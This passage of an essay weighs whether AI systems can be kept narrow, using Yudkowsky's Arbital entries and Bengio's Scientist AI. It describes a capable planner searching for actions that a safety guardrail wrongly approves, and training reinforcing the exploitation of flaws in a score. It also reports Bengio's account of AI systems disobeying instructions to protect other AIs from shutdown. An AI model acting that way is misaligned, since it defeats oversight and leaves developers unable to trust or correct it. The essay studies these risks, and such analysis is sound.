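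Both arguments depend on assumptions that nobody has yet tested in a system of this kind at full scale. The 2026 argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor as a component. Step 4 is mostly about systems that act, so the argument leaves out much of the problem.

### Whether goal-seeking can stay narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has long argued against trying to keep capable goal-seeking systems narrow. He wrote most of the AI safety pages on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. Its entry *Real-world domain* distinguishes a realistic task from one where a system can use anything in reality. A robot driver has a realistic task because it must handle deer and burst tires, but it still acts only by steering, accelerating and braking. If it started a hedge fund and hired someone to drive the car, it would be acting in the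 real world as a whole, where "anything goes so long as it works".

A companion entry, *Rich domain*, explains why such options are hard to rule out. A domain is rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to search for the best strategies, and if they can't use its known rules to exclude particular events. The entry ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than abstract Go. Tic-tac-toe's rules are very simple, but they don't cover the human opponent, the room or the pencil in a real game. Similarly, predicting a protein's shape is a closed problem when AlphaFold does it on a computer, but any experiment in a real laboratory is open to outside influence.

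This argument doesn't depend on links between sciences. The driver with a hedge fund has found that money pays for driving, not that finance and traffic are connected. Yudkowsky's concern would be just as strong if scientific fields were unconnected, and proof that they are all connected would add little to it. MIRI's note on medicine does link knowledge to action, but the link matters only for a system that has a goal and the means to act.

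According to Arbital, a system able to learn new domains would probably also act through them. The hypothesis ranker is a counterexample, since it has learned every domain and can only print a list. Yudkowsky's supporters could reply that a list can be dangerous too. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gives the example of someone asking an honest question-answering system for a plan to cure cancer. The plan would probably involve powerful agents that gain resources in ways people wouldn't want. Gaining resources helps with nearly any goal and is simple to describe, while human values are complicated, so most plans that would work ignore them. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also objects that the answer could include building an AI agent to do the work.

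This objection is more convincing for plans than for hypotheses. A hypothesis such as "this drug blocks that enzyme" leaves little room for a hidden strategy, and a scientist can test it. The objection also seems to depend on the system picking from all possible plans, most of which no person would think of. A system that learned from published research would probably start with plans that look like drug trials. It might consider stranger plans as developers pushed it to find better ones, so the objection gets stronger with more optimization.

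Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. Bengio now wants to build an agent this way. He told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that developers could ask an honest predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal safely, then choose actions based on its answers.

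He also described the main difficulty, which is that if developers train a planner separately from the guardrail that checks its actions, a very capable planner can find the actions that the guardrail misjudges. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1 in 10,000 harmful actions. A planner that searches 100,000 harmful actions would find about ten that get through. Bengio's answer is to have the predictor estimate how far it can trust each of its judgments and reject any action it can't judge reliably. That would help if the predictor's confidence estimates were more reliable than its judgments, which would need testing against a planner that searches for ways past both.

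People also dispute whether a system that takes no actions can do science well. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that working out causes from correlations requires either making assumptions or intervening in the world. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The critic answered that such a system would only index existing knowledge.

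Indexing existing knowledge can still produce discoveries, as the fish oil case shows. The Scientist AI would also receive new experimental results, so it wouldn't have to rely on old correlations. The critic's concern about speed is harder to answer, because a laboratory that lets its AI run experiments directly could get results sooner. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics also think the approach may be less technically solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter.

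Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies that safe AI doesn't need long-term goals that we would be happy to see it pursue with extreme force, because developers don't have to build systems with such goals. It also argues that the book's case is less worrying for AI of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. MIRI also accepts, in its note on medicine, that a narrow system could do useful work.

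So both sides agree that confined systems can do some useful research. They disagree more about whether developers could limit themselves to such systems. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that society should do so, by not building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and building something else instead. A safe design won't be enough by itself if laboratories compete for the best results and those results come from systems with wide permissions.

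### How far scientists resemble optimized systems

People who argue for step 4 often use great scientists as a model for powerful AI, but scientists differ from AI systems in how much effort learning takes, how they are selected and what motivates them.

A scientist who changes fields needs years of study and often writes weaker papers, but a language model that has already read the literature may have little or none of this difficulty. This difference strengthens the case that limits on a model's knowledge are hard to maintain, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to act outside its task.

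Scientists and models differ even more in how they are selected. Over a career, editors, funders and employers might judge a scientist a few hundred times, and colleagues notice things that citation counts don't measure. Developers can score a model on millions of attempts and adjust it after each batch. Suppose a flaw in the score allows a high mark for bad work, and 1 attempt in 10,000 exploits it by accident. A scientist who makes 200 attempts has about a 2% chance of finding the flaw. A model that makes a million attempts will find it about 100 times, and training will reinforce whatever it did each time.

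The same pressure can also keep a system on task. Drexler argues that training a system hard for one well-defined job, such as translation, makes it concentrate on that job. Both effects are plausible, and which one dominates depends on how closely the score matches what the developers want. Accuracy on finished experiments is a close match but citations are not, so studies that use citations to identify the best scientists can't show what hard optimization for good science would produce.

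Scientists also have motives from outside research, including family obligations and fear of disgrace, and they live under laws. Those who change fields don't usually start breaking the law. Developers can't assume that an AI system would have the same restraints, although models that learn from human writing may pick up some human motives. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI systems have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a way to earn reward, but easy to explain as an imitation of how people protect others like themselves.

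Current models could pick up scruples as well as loyalty by imitating people, so the human analogy may be partly right for them. It would fit other designs less well. Max Delbrück moved into biology because he hoped to find a new law of nature. The Scientist AI would have no such hope, and a system rewarded for citations might move into biology because biologists cite more papers.
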